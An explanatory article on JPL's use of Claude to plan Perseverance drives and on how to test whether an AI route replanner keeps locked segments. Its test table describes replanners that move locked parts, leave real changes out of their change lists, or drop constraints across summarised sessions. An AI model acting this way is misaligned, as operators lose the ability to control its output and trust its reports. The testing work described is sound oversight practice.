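NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) has used a language model, Claude, to plan drives on Mars. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Perseverance drove 210 metres on December 8, 2025, and 246 metres on December 10, following waypoints that Claude had chosen. Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples. As an independent check before the rover moved, engineers ran the drive commands through a virtual copy of it and checked more than 500,000 variables.

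NASA JPL says the route was created "without the input of human route planners". Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that engineers reviewed Claude's plans and made minor changes. Part of the route passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples. The rover's own cameras showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did, and the drivers divided that part of the route more precisely than Claude had.

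NASA JPL also writes that the model used the same imagery and data as human planners, but according to Anthropic, Claude had not seen those ground-level images. If the engineers had then asked Claude to replan another part of the drive, the corridor would have been a good section to lock, because their change relied on information that Claude lacked. However, both accounts describe planning new routes, not revising a route with locked parts.

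The engineers estimated that using Claude this way would halve route-planning time. The virtual rover could test whether the commands were safe for the vehicle, and the drivers could judge the ground from better pictures. A planning team would lose some of that protection if it used the time saved for more drives and cut back the review.

### Testing whether a replanner keeps locks

A developer can test any replanner, with or without a language model, on problems small enough to know every correct answer. Suppose the wind now prevents C from reaching Z at all. The approved plan is still A-Y, B-X, C-Z, with A locked to Y. The only feasible plan that keeps the lock is A-Y, B-Z, C-X, at 23 minutes. A replanner that ignores the lock can save four minutes with A-X, B-Z, C-Y, and one that simply repeats the old plan will fail. The following tests use this case:

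| What to test | Set-up | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Lock violations | Ask for a new plan | Plans that move A |
| Unreported changes | Ask for a list of changes as well | Actual changes missing from the list, which should name B and C |
| Failures explained | Lock B to X too, so that no feasible plan remains | Answers that report this and name both locks and C's lost route to Z |
| Locks lost between sessions | Set the lock, then close and reopen the session or let the software summarise it | Locks missing from the list, locks listed but broken, and released locks that have come back |

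The test set needs both possible and impossible problems, because a replanner that always reported failure would otherwise pass the third test. Yuan and colleagues included 125 impossible itineraries among their 500 cases with a single disruption. The software identified between 48% and 100% of them, depending on the model and method. DeepSeek V4 Flash identified all 125 when it edited itineraries directly, but only 85 when it extracted the requirements for the solver. The developer should therefore test the language model together with the rest of the system.

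Each test needs repeated runs, because a language model may answer the same request differently each time. If 100 independent runs produce no violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a violation.

The session test should start with the hardest conditions that operators are likely to create. Wang and colleagues found that summaries usually retained a constraint better when it came near the end of a session or began with "This is an important constraint". The tester should therefore state some locks early in the session, in passing and as prohibitions, and count how many remain after one, ten and thirty summaries.

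The tests are worth running both with and without the outside check. Running them without it shows how often the model's plans will need rejecting. When the check is on, no plan that breaks a recorded lock should get through, so even one violation points to a fault in the check or a way around it. The developer should repeat the tests whenever the language model changes, since Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex differed fivefold in how many rules their summaries lost.
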